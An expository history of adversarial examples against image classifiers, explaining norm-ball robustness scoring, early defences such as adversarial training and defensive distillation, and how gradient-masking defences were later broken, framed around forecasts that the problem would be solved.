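# Forecasts that adversarial robustness in image classifiers would be solved

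## Adversarial examples and how robustness is scored

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "stop sign". An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make the classifier err. The best-known ones look, to a person, just like an ordinary photograph that the program labels correctly. Researchers have known since 2013 that neural networks, which nearly all modern image classifiers use, have this weakness. They have tried to remove it ever since, and some expected an early fix. Whether they were right depends on what counts as a fix, and the field's standard score for robustness measures less than a casual reader would suppose.

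A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. The classifier turns this list into one score per class and returns the class with the highest score. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018), in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, use traffic signs to explain how a classifier is built. An engineer picks an architecture, which is a family of functions with adjustable parameters, and a training procedure sets the parameters to minimise the error over a large collection of labelled images. The trained classifier divides the space of all possible images into classes, but its borders only roughly follow the true ones. An attacker looks for images that the two sets of borders place in different classes.

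Three datasets recur in this work. MNIST has 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 10,000 of them for testing. CIFAR-10, described in Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck, also with 10,000 for testing. The version of ImageNet described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) has about 1.28 million training images, with photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, 120 of them dog breeds.

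### The norm-ball game

Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example", uses it broadly in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018). The attacker need not start from an existing photograph or keep the change small. A photograph of an apple in a mesh bag counts if the photographer chose the setting to confuse the model. An example still counts if it fails to fool the model, so it makes sense to measure a model's error rate on adversarial examples.

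Most researchers have worked with something narrower, because most of them have played one game. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, went through the literature on defences and inferred a common set of rules from well over fifty papers, many of which never stated them clearly. The attacker receives an image drawn at random from the test data and may change it, but only up to a fixed size. The model labels the changed image. If the label is wrong, the attacker wins. (In the "targeted" version the attacker must produce one particular wrong label.)

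The limit on how much an image can be changed lets researchers score a classifier's answer without paying a person to label the new image. If the new image is close enough to one that already has a label, they can use the same label. Goodfellow calls this setup a toy game that, like the fruit fly in biology, is convenient to study and difficult enough to be interesting. By this reasoning, the limit should be as large as possible without changing what the picture shows. Many papers instead say the change must be small so that nobody notices it, which Goodfellow considers a misconception.

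Closeness needs a measure. Write $x$ for the original image and $x'$ for the changed one, each as a list of numbers between 0 and 1. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single number:

$$\|x'-x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i|$$

The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance:

$$\|x'-x\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}$$

The norm ball around $x$ is the set of all images within some distance $\epsilon$ of it, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget.

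*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard for the field and adopted the budgets that were already customary. On CIFAR-10 the L-infinity budget is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image at once, each by at most 8 steps up or down, about 3% of the range. On ImageNet the budget is 4/255. The L2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which allows an attacker to move one value through half its range, or all 3,072 by a little over 2 steps each.

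Goodfellow prefers L-infinity and illustrates why with MNIST. Adding random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel to a picture of a 4 leaves an obvious 4 but moves the picture an L2 distance of 4.8, while a 4 and a 9 elsewhere in the dataset are only 2.83 apart. An L2 ball large enough to include the harmless noise would therefore also include pictures of other digits, so its images would not all share a label. Under L-infinity, the noise measures 0.3 and the closest pair of different digits is 0.76 apart, leaving out the 1s, many of which look like 7s. None of these distances matches human perception very well, though. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but, for most images, a large one by any of these measures.

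The rules must also specify what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and knows its defence, which turns the attack into an optimisation problem. The attacker computes the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the pixels raise the model's error fastest, moves the image in that direction, projects it back into the norm ball if it has left, and repeats. This is projected gradient descent, the standard attack. A black-box attacker lacks the parameters but may have other access. Some can submit images and see the model's probabilities, some see only the final label, and some cannot query the model at all. Even without queries, an attacker can train a separate network on the same task, make adversarial examples against it, and hope that they transfer to the target. Goodfellow cites an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which images built to fool four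 ImageNet classifiers left a fifth classifier with an accuracy between 0 and 6%, though the changes were more than four times as large as the usual budget for ImageNet allows.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends assuming a white-box attacker. The principle comes from cryptography, where a system has to stay secure even when everything about it except a replaceable key is public. A model that withstands white-box attackers will also withstand black-box ones, but the reverse does not hold. If the attacker has to commit first, the defender can train on the attacks and usually wins. In the white-box game, the defender commits first and the attacker adapts, which Goodfellow named as the main reason the problem was still unsolved in 2018.

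### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget. With $f(x)$ for the model's label and $y_i$ for the true label of image $x_i$, the robust accuracy over $n$ test images is

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : f(x') = y_i \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x_i\| \le \epsilon\,\}$$

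A single bad point anywhere in the ball is enough to lose the image.

If a network labels 87 of 100 CIFAR-10 test images correctly, the other 13 also count as errors under attack, because the attacker is allowed to leave an image unchanged. If the attacker then finds a change within 8/255 that produces a wrong label for 43 of the 87, the network still labels 44 correctly. Its clean accuracy is 87%, its robust accuracy is 44%, and its robustness gap, clean minus robust, is 43 points. These are roughly the RobustBench scores of a well-known 2018 network that was trained on adversarial examples made against it as it learned, a method called adversarial training. A comparable network with ordinary training labels 95 of 100 clean images correctly and none under attack.

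The gap between clean and robust accuracy can mislead on its own. Another network on the same leaderboard has a clean accuracy of 44.73% and a robust accuracy of 32.64%. Its gap is only 12 points, but it mislabels more than half of ordinary images. Smaller losses of clean accuracy are common among robust models. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) took 98 robust CIFAR-10 models, which average 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy, and matched nearly all of them with ordinary networks of the same or a related design. The robust models' clean accuracy was 7.59 points lower on average, or 7.92 points lower when counting only exact matches.

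### Why a measured score is an upper bound

Nobody can find the robust accuracy of a useful network by testing every image in each norm ball. Each of an image's 3,072 values can change by up to 8 steps in either direction, which gives it up to 17 settings, so one norm ball can hold $17^{3072}$ images, a number with about 3,780 digits. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so in practice no known method does it quickly at scale.

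Researchers estimate robust accuracy by running an attack and counting the images it fails to turn into fooling images. If the attack finds a fooling version of an image, the network is not robust on that image. If it finds none, a better search might still succeed, so the measured accuracy is only an upper bound. Suppose an attack on 100 images fails on 44, and a stronger attack then succeeds on 4 of those. The upper bound falls from 44% to 40%, and further attacks can lower it but never raise it.

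A defence's measured accuracy can fall a long way under stronger attacks. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) tested several published defences against such attacks, including one that needs no gradient. Accuracy fell from 75% to 0% for one defence on ImageNet, and from 75% to under 10% for one on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained network with 87% clean accuracy held up far better, scoring 47% at the time and losing only three points since.

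Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried to make such testing routine. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the model still classified correctly after the earlier attacks. Two are gradient searches that adjust their own step size, one looks for the smallest change that moves an image into another class, and one is a black-box search. They ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases the score was lower than the paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%.

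AutoAttack became the standard test for RobustBench. The benchmark's founders exclude models that have zero gradients, act partly at random, or run an optimisation for every image, because standard attacks tend to fail on these models even when they are no more robust. AutoAttack can also overstate the robustness of models they admit. One network scores 75.28% against AutoAttack but 73.10% against a version adapted to the network's design, and the lower score moves it from first to second on the leaderboard. Bunzel still lists it as the most robust model, with a score of 75.28%.

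A certified defence proves, for some images, that no change within the budget alters the classifier's answer. The share of images that are both correctly labelled and covered by a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy. If proofs cover 30 of 100 images in this way and 40 are still classified correctly under the best attack, the true robust accuracy is between 30% and 40%. The RobustBench entry with 44.73% clean accuracy has proofs for 32.24% of images and a measured robust accuracy of 32.64%, so its true figure is known to within 0.4 percentage points. Such a small gap is unusual, and the provable figure is often far below the measured one for networks that were not trained with a proof in mind.

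### What "solved" could mean

A forecast that adversarial robustness will be solved may mean that robust accuracy inside the norm ball will come close to clean accuracy, with clean accuracy still high. On CIFAR-10, that would mean classifying well over 90 of 100 images correctly both before and after the attack. Anyone can check such a claim, but a high score stays provisional as long as a better attack might appear. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works.

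A more demanding standard is a proof of robustness for nearly all the images. It would rule out successful attacks on those images, but only for changes inside the ball that the proof describes. Goodfellow notes that the most trusted MNIST network of the time, which was robust under the L-infinity measure, broke when attackers switched to L1, the sum of the sizes of all the changes. The certified defences of 2018 were also tied to one norm ball.

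People outside the field probably take "solved" to mean that attackers cannot fool the system in use. Robustness within a norm ball is weak evidence of that. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes invisible, and could not find a compelling one. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag on it. Spammers make their images from scratch. Someone pirating a boxing match can crop the picture or film it off a television, because the audience doesn't mind.

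Carlini and colleagues concede that the game does not match real threats, but argue that a model which fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. Resisting tiny changes is therefore necessary for robustness, even if it isn't sufficient. That seems right, but it is less clear that the game is a good use of effort, because robust training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone should want a stop-sign classifier that resists invisible changes but does worse on ordinary signs.

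### Three kinds of forecast

The best evidence of what people believed about a solution at the time is a dated prediction, written before the outcome was known. Even these can be too vague to score. In July 2018 Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot suggested that tools for verifying models "could help defenders eventually gain a fundamental advantage". No later event could refute this, because of the words "could" and "eventually". A dated prediction is much more useful if it also names a quantity and a year.

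Other expectations are known only from later recollections. A slide from Goodfellow's 2018 keynote, under a heading about the game's disappointing outcome, records the hope that "something simple", perhaps Bayesian neural networks, would solve the problem and carry over to inputs outside the norm ball. This is a candid admission from a central figure, but Goodfellow wrote it after the hope had faded, and may have remembered the hope as stronger or weaker than it was. The slide also doesn't show when the hope was strongest or what odds went with it.

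Then there are research bets, such as the defences people built, the larger networks they trained and the approaches they funded. By the time Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues described their leaderboard, there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples. A paper that proposes a defence shows that its authors thought the idea worth trying, but not that they thought it likely to succeed, since a researcher can reasonably spend a year on an idea with a one-in-ten chance of working. Counting each defence as a prediction of success would make the field look much more confident than it may have been.

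## 2013 to early 2017: the expectation of a quick solution

In the 2018 keynote, Goodfellow said that until about 2013, image classifiers made so many ordinary mistakes that few researchers cared about deliberately induced ones. In his account, the remaining errors looked strange only once programs began to match people on some vision benchmarks. Security researchers had started earlier. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) complain that newcomers date the study of attacks on machine learning from 2014, although it goes back at least to 2004. The early targets were programs such as spam filters, which faced real attackers from the start.

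### Two discoveries in 2013

The first of the two 2013 papers came from this security tradition. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (a 2013 conference paper that they posted online in 2017), studied classifiers that give each input a score and label it malicious if the score is above zero. Their attack lowers the score by gradient descent while keeping the altered input within a maximum distance of the original. To demonstrate this, they altered a handwritten 3 until a simple classifier classified it as a 7.

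Their main test was on classifiers that detect malware in PDF files. The classifiers counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file. Removing content from a PDF tends to break it, so the attacker could only add keywords. Adding five to ten was enough to get almost any malicious file past a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the counts. Attackers who could not see the classifier did nearly as well by training a copy on 100 files that the classifier had labelled.

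Neural networks seemed much harder to fool because their score was almost flat over large regions, so the gradient search stopped after a few steps. When Biggio and colleagues added a second term that pulled the search towards files resembling legitimate ones, it continued and found ways past the networks too. Researchers later named this effect gradient masking, and it misled people for years. Biggio and colleagues also sketched some remedies, including adding the attack samples to the training set, and warned that better security would probably increase false alarms.

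Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, came to the problem from the other side. They wanted to understand what networks learn, and they assumed that a network which does well on new photographs would at least be stable very close to a photograph it already gets right. To test this, they picked an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, and searched for the smallest change $r$ that would produce that label:

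$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

The second condition keeps all $m$ pixel values within the legal range. Solving the problem exactly is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's error on the label $l$, and adjusted the weight until the network assigned that label.

The search succeeded for every network and every image they tried. They made AlexNet, the network that had won the 2012 ImageNet contest, label randomly chosen photographs "ostrich". The typical change to a pixel value was about 0.65% of the range, or less than two of the 255 steps in an image file. Random noise was far less effective. One network still classified half of a set of digits correctly under noise so heavy that a person could hardly make them out.

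The errors also carried over between networks. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Adversarial examples made against a network from the first half fooled one from the second half 5.9% of the time, against 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. After they enlarged the changes, the rates rose to 43% and 2.7%. So the examples were not an accident of one training run.

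Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples were like the rational numbers, extremely rare yet close to every point, but conceded that they had no deep understanding of this. They computed an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change to its input. Multiplying their bounds for the eight layers gives a factor of roughly 790,000, not counting the network's normalisation steps. A large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist, but a small one would rule them out. They therefore suggested "a simple regularization", a training penalty to keep the bounds low. They said this might reduce ordinary errors and made no promise about attacks.

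### The linear explanation

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks were vulnerable because they were too linear. This was a much simpler explanation than the one many people had given, which blamed the complicated, highly non-linear shape of the functions that networks compute.

Take a linear classifier that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. With $w$ for the weights and $\eta$ for the attacker's change, the score of the changed image is

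$$w^\top(x+\eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta$$

Suppose the attacker may change each pixel value by at most $\epsilon$. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds $\epsilon$ to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracts $\epsilon$ from every pixel with a negative weight, which gives $\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. With $n$ pixel values and weights of average magnitude $m$ (not the $m$ in the search above), the score rises by $\epsilon m n$. The effect on the score therefore grows with the number of pixel values, while the change to each one stays within $\epsilon$.

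Suppose that a classifier of CIFAR-10 images calls a picture a cat if its score is above zero, that a certain cat scores 2, and that every weight has a size of 0.05. An attacker with the usual budget of 8/255 can push the score down by

$$\frac{8}{255} \times 0.05 \times 3072 \approx 4.8$$

and the cat now scores −2.8. Each pixel contributed less than 0.002. If the attacker had chosen the direction of each change by tossing a coin, most of the contributions would have cancelled, and the score would typically have moved by about 0.09. This explains why networks shrug off noise but fail against a much smaller change that somebody has aimed. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has about 150,000 values, changes of a single step out of 255 would shift the score by almost 30 if the weights were the same size.

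Modern networks are not linear, but their designers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated the network as if it were linear close to the image. With $J(\theta,x,y)$ for the error that a network with parameters $\theta$ makes on image $x$ with true label $y$, their attack is

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\right)$$

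In the fast gradient sign method, the attacker computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the error. This takes a single step, whereas the search used by Szegedy and colleagues needed many steps for each image. In the best-known example, a network labelled a picture a panda with 60% confidence before the change and a gibbon with 99% confidence after it. On MNIST, with a budget of a quarter of the pixel range, the method produced error rates of 99.9% on a linear classifier and 89.4% on a maxout network, a type of neural network with piecewise linear units.

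The linear view also accounted for transfer. If separate networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier, an adversarial image made to fool one will tend to fool the others. When a maxout network and a linear classifier both mislabelled an adversarial example, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that the linear view did not explain all of the shared mistakes.

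### The first defences

Szegedy and colleagues had already tried training on adversarial examples. They mixed a pool of these examples into the MNIST training set and continually replaced part of the pool with new ones. Error on ordinary test images fell below 1.2%, compared with about 1.3% for the best usual method on a network of that size. They did not report the error rate under attack, and their search for adversarial examples was so slow that larger experiments required a lot of computation.

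The fast method removed that obstacle. In their version of adversarial training, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on an equal mix of its error on clean images and its error on adversarial examples, which they regenerated as the network changed. The equal weighting was their initial guess, and it worked well enough that they did not tune it. Error on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Error on clean images also fell, from 0.94% to an average of 0.78% with a larger network.

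That was an impressive result for a first attempt. But the test used the same one-step attack that had supplied the training examples, so it shows only that robust accuracy was no higher than 82.1%. When the network made a mistake, its average confidence was still 81.4%. Goodfellow and colleagues claimed only to have partially corrected the problem, and noted that nobody had yet built a resistant model that matched the best accuracy on clean images.

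Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, put a second network in front of the classifier to clean the image. It removed much of the attacker's change, but when they attacked the two networks together, they could fool the pair with even smaller changes than the classifier alone had required. They then proposed a training penalty that made the network's response smoother, and reported greater robustness with little loss of accuracy.

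The most confident claims came with defensive distillation, by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. Distillation was an existing way of training a small network to copy a larger one. The last step of a classifier turns its raw scores $z_i$ into probabilities, and a setting called the temperature, $T$, controls how sharply:

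$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_l e^{z_l/T}}$$

With two classes whose raw scores are 6 and 2, a temperature of 1 gives the first class a probability of 98%, and a temperature of 20 gives it 55%. Papernot and colleagues trained a network at a high temperature and recorded its probabilities for every training image. They then trained a second network of the same design, at the same temperature, to reproduce these probabilities instead of the plain labels. They set the temperature back to 1 when they used the second network. They expected this network to respond more smoothly, because "70% a 7 and 30% a 1" holds more information about an untidy digit than "7" does.

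To test the defense, Papernot and colleagues took 100 images from each dataset and tried to turn each into all nine wrong classes, changing at most 112 values by a large amount. The attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 points. The gradients the attack relied on shrank by a factor of up to $10^{30}$, which they took as a sign of a smoother and safer network.

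They wrote that the method "does not start an arms race", because an attacker who knew of it would have no clear way to exploit it, and that it laid a new foundation for securing deep learning. In the same paper, however, they called their theoretical analysis an initial step and said that the defence might still be vulnerable to other attacks, including the fast gradient sign method, although they thought it would probably help against those too. By August 2016, the stronger attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) had shown that the defence was of limited value.

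### Who expected what

The most direct evidence that people expected a quick solution is the slide from the 2018 keynote on which Goodfellow recalled a hope for "something simple". The slide gives no date for that hope, so what people wrote at the time matters more.

In a second recollection, the September slide deck *Developments in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Tramèr (2019) concludes that the norm-ball game "has proven more challenging than expected", but does not say who had expected what, or when.

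Goodfellow's writing from the time was less optimistic than the recalled mood. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", his 2014 paper with Shlens and Szegedy, comes closest to it. The paper presents the discovery of the flaw as "an opportunity to fix it" and calls the criticism of deep networks "somewhat misguided", because such networks can at least represent a function that resists attack. It also allows that the whole family of models might be intrinsically flawed, and it gives no estimate of how long a fix would take.

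*Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, an undated article by Goodfellow for the website KDnuggets, probably from 2015, lists myths about adversarial examples. The summary at the top includes the myth that they "can be easily solved". Goodfellow's own, narrower wording of the myth was that standard regularization (the usual techniques for stopping a model from fitting its training data too closely) would easily solve them. Goodfellow had tried several of these techniques, including averaging over many models and adding noise in training, and none had worked. The article calls the problem "recalcitrant".

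This doesn't contradict the later recollection. Someone can think that the standard techniques are useless and still expect adversarial training to work, and the article describes networks with adversarial training as the most resistant models so far. The article is also evidence that other people held the belief Goodfellow was correcting, since he would have had little reason to correct it otherwise, but he did not name any of them.

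By October 2016 the tone was less optimistic. *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* (Goodfellow, 2016), the slides for a Berkeley lecture, lists a dozen failed defences, including weight decay, error-correcting codes and cleaning the image with a second network. The conclusion begins "Attacking is easy" and "Defending is difficult". Goodfellow still expresses some hope. After noting on one slide that ordinary training does not lead networks to the right function, he adds, "But we can fix that..."

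In early 2017, Goodfellow and Papernot's *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* compared the state of defence to a game of whack-a-mole. A network trained against fast one-step attacks usually resisted new one-step examples, but slower attacks with many steps usually fooled it. Goodfellow and Papernot now thought that both adversarial training and distillation had partly worked by hiding the gradient. They wrote that nobody knew whether a complete defence would ever be found. It might be theoretically hopeless, or an optimal strategy might give the defender the advantage, as in cryptography. Their doubts about the two methods carry more weight than an outsider's would, because Goodfellow had designed the first practical form of adversarial training and Papernot had led the work on distillation.

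Krakovna (2017) was somewhat more hopeful. In *Machine Learning Security at ICLR 2017*, a conference report from 1 May, Krakovna judged that attacks were still ahead "but the defense side is starting to catch up". The report cited new methods for detecting adversarial examples, and experiments that extended adversarial training to larger models and datasets and found that bigger models resisted attacks better. Krakovna did not predict when defenses would draw level.

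Some of the public evidence was also discouraging. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had worked on a related weakness, in which a network confidently labels images that look like nothing in particular. *When DNNs go wrong*, a 2017 summary, recounts that they trained a network to reject such images, made new ones to fool it, and repeated the cycle, and that the new images still fooled the network after fifteen rounds.

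These statements suggest that Goodfellow was hopeful in about 2014 and that much of the hope had gone by late 2016. None of them gives a year, a target for robust accuracy or a probability for a solution, so nobody can score them as forecasts. The most confident ones came from researchers describing their own new defence, who had a reason to be optimistic. Many researchers may well have expected a quick solution, but the evidence is thin. It consists largely of one person's memory and a myth that the same person thought worth correcting.

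### Why a quick solution looked plausible

Optimism was reasonable in 2014 because computer vision had just made rapid progress. In an interview with Conn (2017, *Transcript*), Goodfellow recalled that the winners of the 2012 ImageNet contest had half the error rate of the second-place team, using a technique that most people in computer vision had not taken seriously. A few years earlier, many researchers had thought it mathematically infeasible to train deep networks. Once somebody had done it, others found it much easier than they had believed, and Goodfellow compared this to runners after the first four-minute mile. People who had lived through that had reason to expect that the next embarrassing failure would also be easier to fix than it looked.

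The same interview contains a warning against reading too much into the pattern. Programs had been learning games by playing against themselves since 1959, but none that learned this way beat a top Go player until 2016. More importantly, robustness differs from the earlier benchmarks because an attacker can examine an improved classifier and choose new images. The photographs in the ImageNet test stay the same for every classifier, so improvements on it are permanent.

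The second reason for hope was that the cause seemed simple. If networks fail because they are too linear, making them less linear should help. Goodfellow and colleagues had some support for this from RBF networks, which respond strongly only to inputs close to a stored pattern. A shallow RBF network still mislabelled 55.4% of adversarial MNIST digits, but its average confidence in these mistakes was only 1.2%. However, such networks were poor at recognising inputs that varied much from the stored patterns, and the deeper versions that might have done better proved very hard to train. Goodfellow and colleagues hoped that better training methods would eventually produce networks that were both robust and accurate.

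Researchers were still basing defences on the idea several years later. In talk slides, Carlini (2019) traces one of them, thermometer encoding, to the claim that networks are "overly linear". Thermometer encoding, which Goodfellow invented with three others, replaces each pixel value with a row of ten switches, and brighter pixels turn on more of them. A value of 0.13 turns on two, and 0.97 turns on all ten. The network can give each switch its own weight, so its response to brightness no longer has to be linear.

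Finally, there was an argument that a solution had to exist. Unlike a linear classifier, a network with enough units can approximate any function to any accuracy, including one that correctly labels every image in every norm ball. Goodfellow also pointed out in the KDnuggets article that people are a working example, since the changes that make a network misclassify an image do not confuse them. On this view, the network could represent the right function, and training had merely failed to find it. The argument is sound, but it puts no limit on how much data or computation the search might need, so it gives no reason to expect a solution soon.

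*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) cast doubt on the linear explanation by examining the regions within which a network is exactly linear. If the explanation held strictly, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region or nearly so. The paper found many boundaries between them, and the direction chosen by the fast gradient sign method crossed boundaries more densely than random directions did.

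## 2016 to 2025: defences that failed when attacked directly

Defensive distillation, which had cut one attack's success rate on MNIST from 95.89% to 0.45%, was broken after about eight months. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (July 2016), Carlini and Wagner made small changes to that attack and raised its success rate against distilled networks to 96.4%. The modified attack altered an average of 36 pixels per digit, fewer than the 112 that Papernot and colleagues had allowed. Against an ordinary network it succeeded 86% of the time and altered 45 pixels. The comparison is slightly unfair because Carlini and Wagner had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but the results show no sign that distillation offered protection.

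### How a defence hides the gradient

The first attack had failed for a numerical reason. The strongest version of distillation trained the network at a temperature of 100, and the network compensated by learning to produce raw scores about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of a network's raw scores summed to 5.8 on average without distillation and 482 with it. At test time the temperature returns to 1, so the scores are no longer divided by 100.

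When an ordinary network gives two classes scores of 6 and 2, the distilled network gives them 600 and 200. The second class then has a probability of about $e^{-400}$, which a computer working with 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The network's computed error on the image is exactly zero, and it stays zero after a small change to any pixel. The gradient is therefore zero too, and an attack that follows it leaves the image unchanged. Images that fool the network still exist, about as close to the original as they are for the ordinary network.

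This is gradient masking, the same effect that had stopped the search of Biggio and colleagues in 2013. Carlini and Wagner got round it by dividing the scores by the temperature again. With $Z(x)$ for the raw scores and $T$ for the temperature, they attacked

$$\hat F(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Z(x)/T)$$

where softmax is the step that turns scores into probabilities. Division doesn't change which score is highest, so any image that fools $\hat F$ also fools the real network.

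A month later, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the same two researchers presented new attacks that succeeded on every image they tried against distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Distillation did force somewhat larger changes to the images, raising the average L2 distance from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10.

In the same month, Papernot and McDaniel (2016), who had helped invent defensive distillation, reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that it still stopped the fast gradient sign method and the original attack.

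That was true, though Carlini and Wagner could not fully explain the first of these results. However, both attacks were older than the one that had broken the defence. In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (May 2017), Papernot and McDaniel accepted that attackers could now evade the method, and proposed a variant.

### Two ways round a hidden gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) turned such repairs into general techniques. The first deals with defences that contain a step with no useful gradient. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to the nearest tenth before the network reads the image. Both 0.43 and 0.431 become 0.4, so a tiny change has no effect and the gradient is zero. But an attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 can raise 0.43 to 0.461, which the defence rounds to 0.5.

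Write $g$ for the rounding step and $f$ for the network, so that the defended classifier computes $f(g(x))$. Because $g(x)$ is always close to $x$, the attacker treats $g$ as if it did nothing when working out the gradient at the current image $\hat x$:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)}$$

The attacker rounds the image, runs the network on the result, computes the network's gradient there, applies that gradient to the unrounded image, and repeats. The same method works for any step inside a network that lacks a useful gradient, if the attacker can find a smooth function that roughly matches it. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation, because the smooth function replaces the real step only when the attacker computes the gradient. Using the smooth function to run the network as well worked much worse or not at all.

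The second technique deals with randomness. Some defences resize the image by a random amount, or switch off random parts of the network, each time they classify. A gradient computed from one random draw shows how to fool that draw, and the next draw may be different. The attacker therefore averages over many. With $t$ for a random transformation and $t_1,\dots,t_n$ for $n$ independent draws of it,

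$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t[f(t(x))] = \mathbb{E}_t[\nabla_x f(t(x))] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

Expectation over transformation averages the gradient over $n$ random draws. If the draws are independent, the random part of the average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so 40 draws reduce it about sixfold.

Gradient masking also has signs that a defence's inventors can check for. An attacker who knows the network should do at least as well as one who doesn't, and an attack that takes many small steps should beat one that takes a single large step. An attacker with an unlimited budget, meaning no limit on how far each pixel can change, should always win. One later defence kept almost 40% of its CIFAR-10 accuracy at a budget of 0.5, half the pixel range. At that budget an attacker can turn every picture into the same plain grey square, so no classifier can be right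 more than one time in ten. The attack had clearly failed to search properly, but the inventors had cited the curve of accuracy against budget as evidence that their defence did not mask gradients.

### Ten detectors and nine conference papers

By 2017 some researchers were trying to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of labelling them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. Some used a second network trained to spot altered images, and others looked for unusual statistics in the pixels or in the classifier's inner layers.

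Carlini and Wagner tested the ten detectors against three kinds of attacker. The first did not know a detector existed and simply used a strong attack, which made six of the ten much less effective than their inventors had believed. The second, a white-box attacker, searched for images that fooled the classifier and the detector together, and defeated all ten. The third knew the method but not its parameters, trained a copy to practise on, and also defeated all ten. A detector counted as defeated only if it did no better than a coin toss even when the defender accepted false alarms on half of all ordinary images, though a real product could hardly tolerate 1%.

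Five of the ten defences did not force the attacker to make larger changes on either MNIST or CIFAR-10. The best one, which switched off random units in the network and checked whether its output varied, forced changes 85% larger on MNIST and 95% larger on CIFAR-10. This is a real gain but from a very low base, since changes that fool an undefended CIFAR-10 network are too small to see.

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes attacks that used small changes to images to defeat combinations of weak detectors. In these tests, the combinations were little better than the individual detectors.

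In the most comprehensive study, Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences in papers accepted for the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's main conferences, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They attacked each one within the limits its inventors had set on the attacker. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the attacks broke six of these completely and one in part.

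One of the six was thermometer encoding, whose on-off switches have no useful gradient. Its inventors had reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they combined it with adversarial training. In their own tests, images made against a different network cut accuracy to 67%, further than their white-box attack did, which was a warning sign. Athalye and colleagues replaced each switch with a ramp when computing gradients and cut accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept 47% under their attacks. The combination did worse because the inventors had trained it against their own weak attack.

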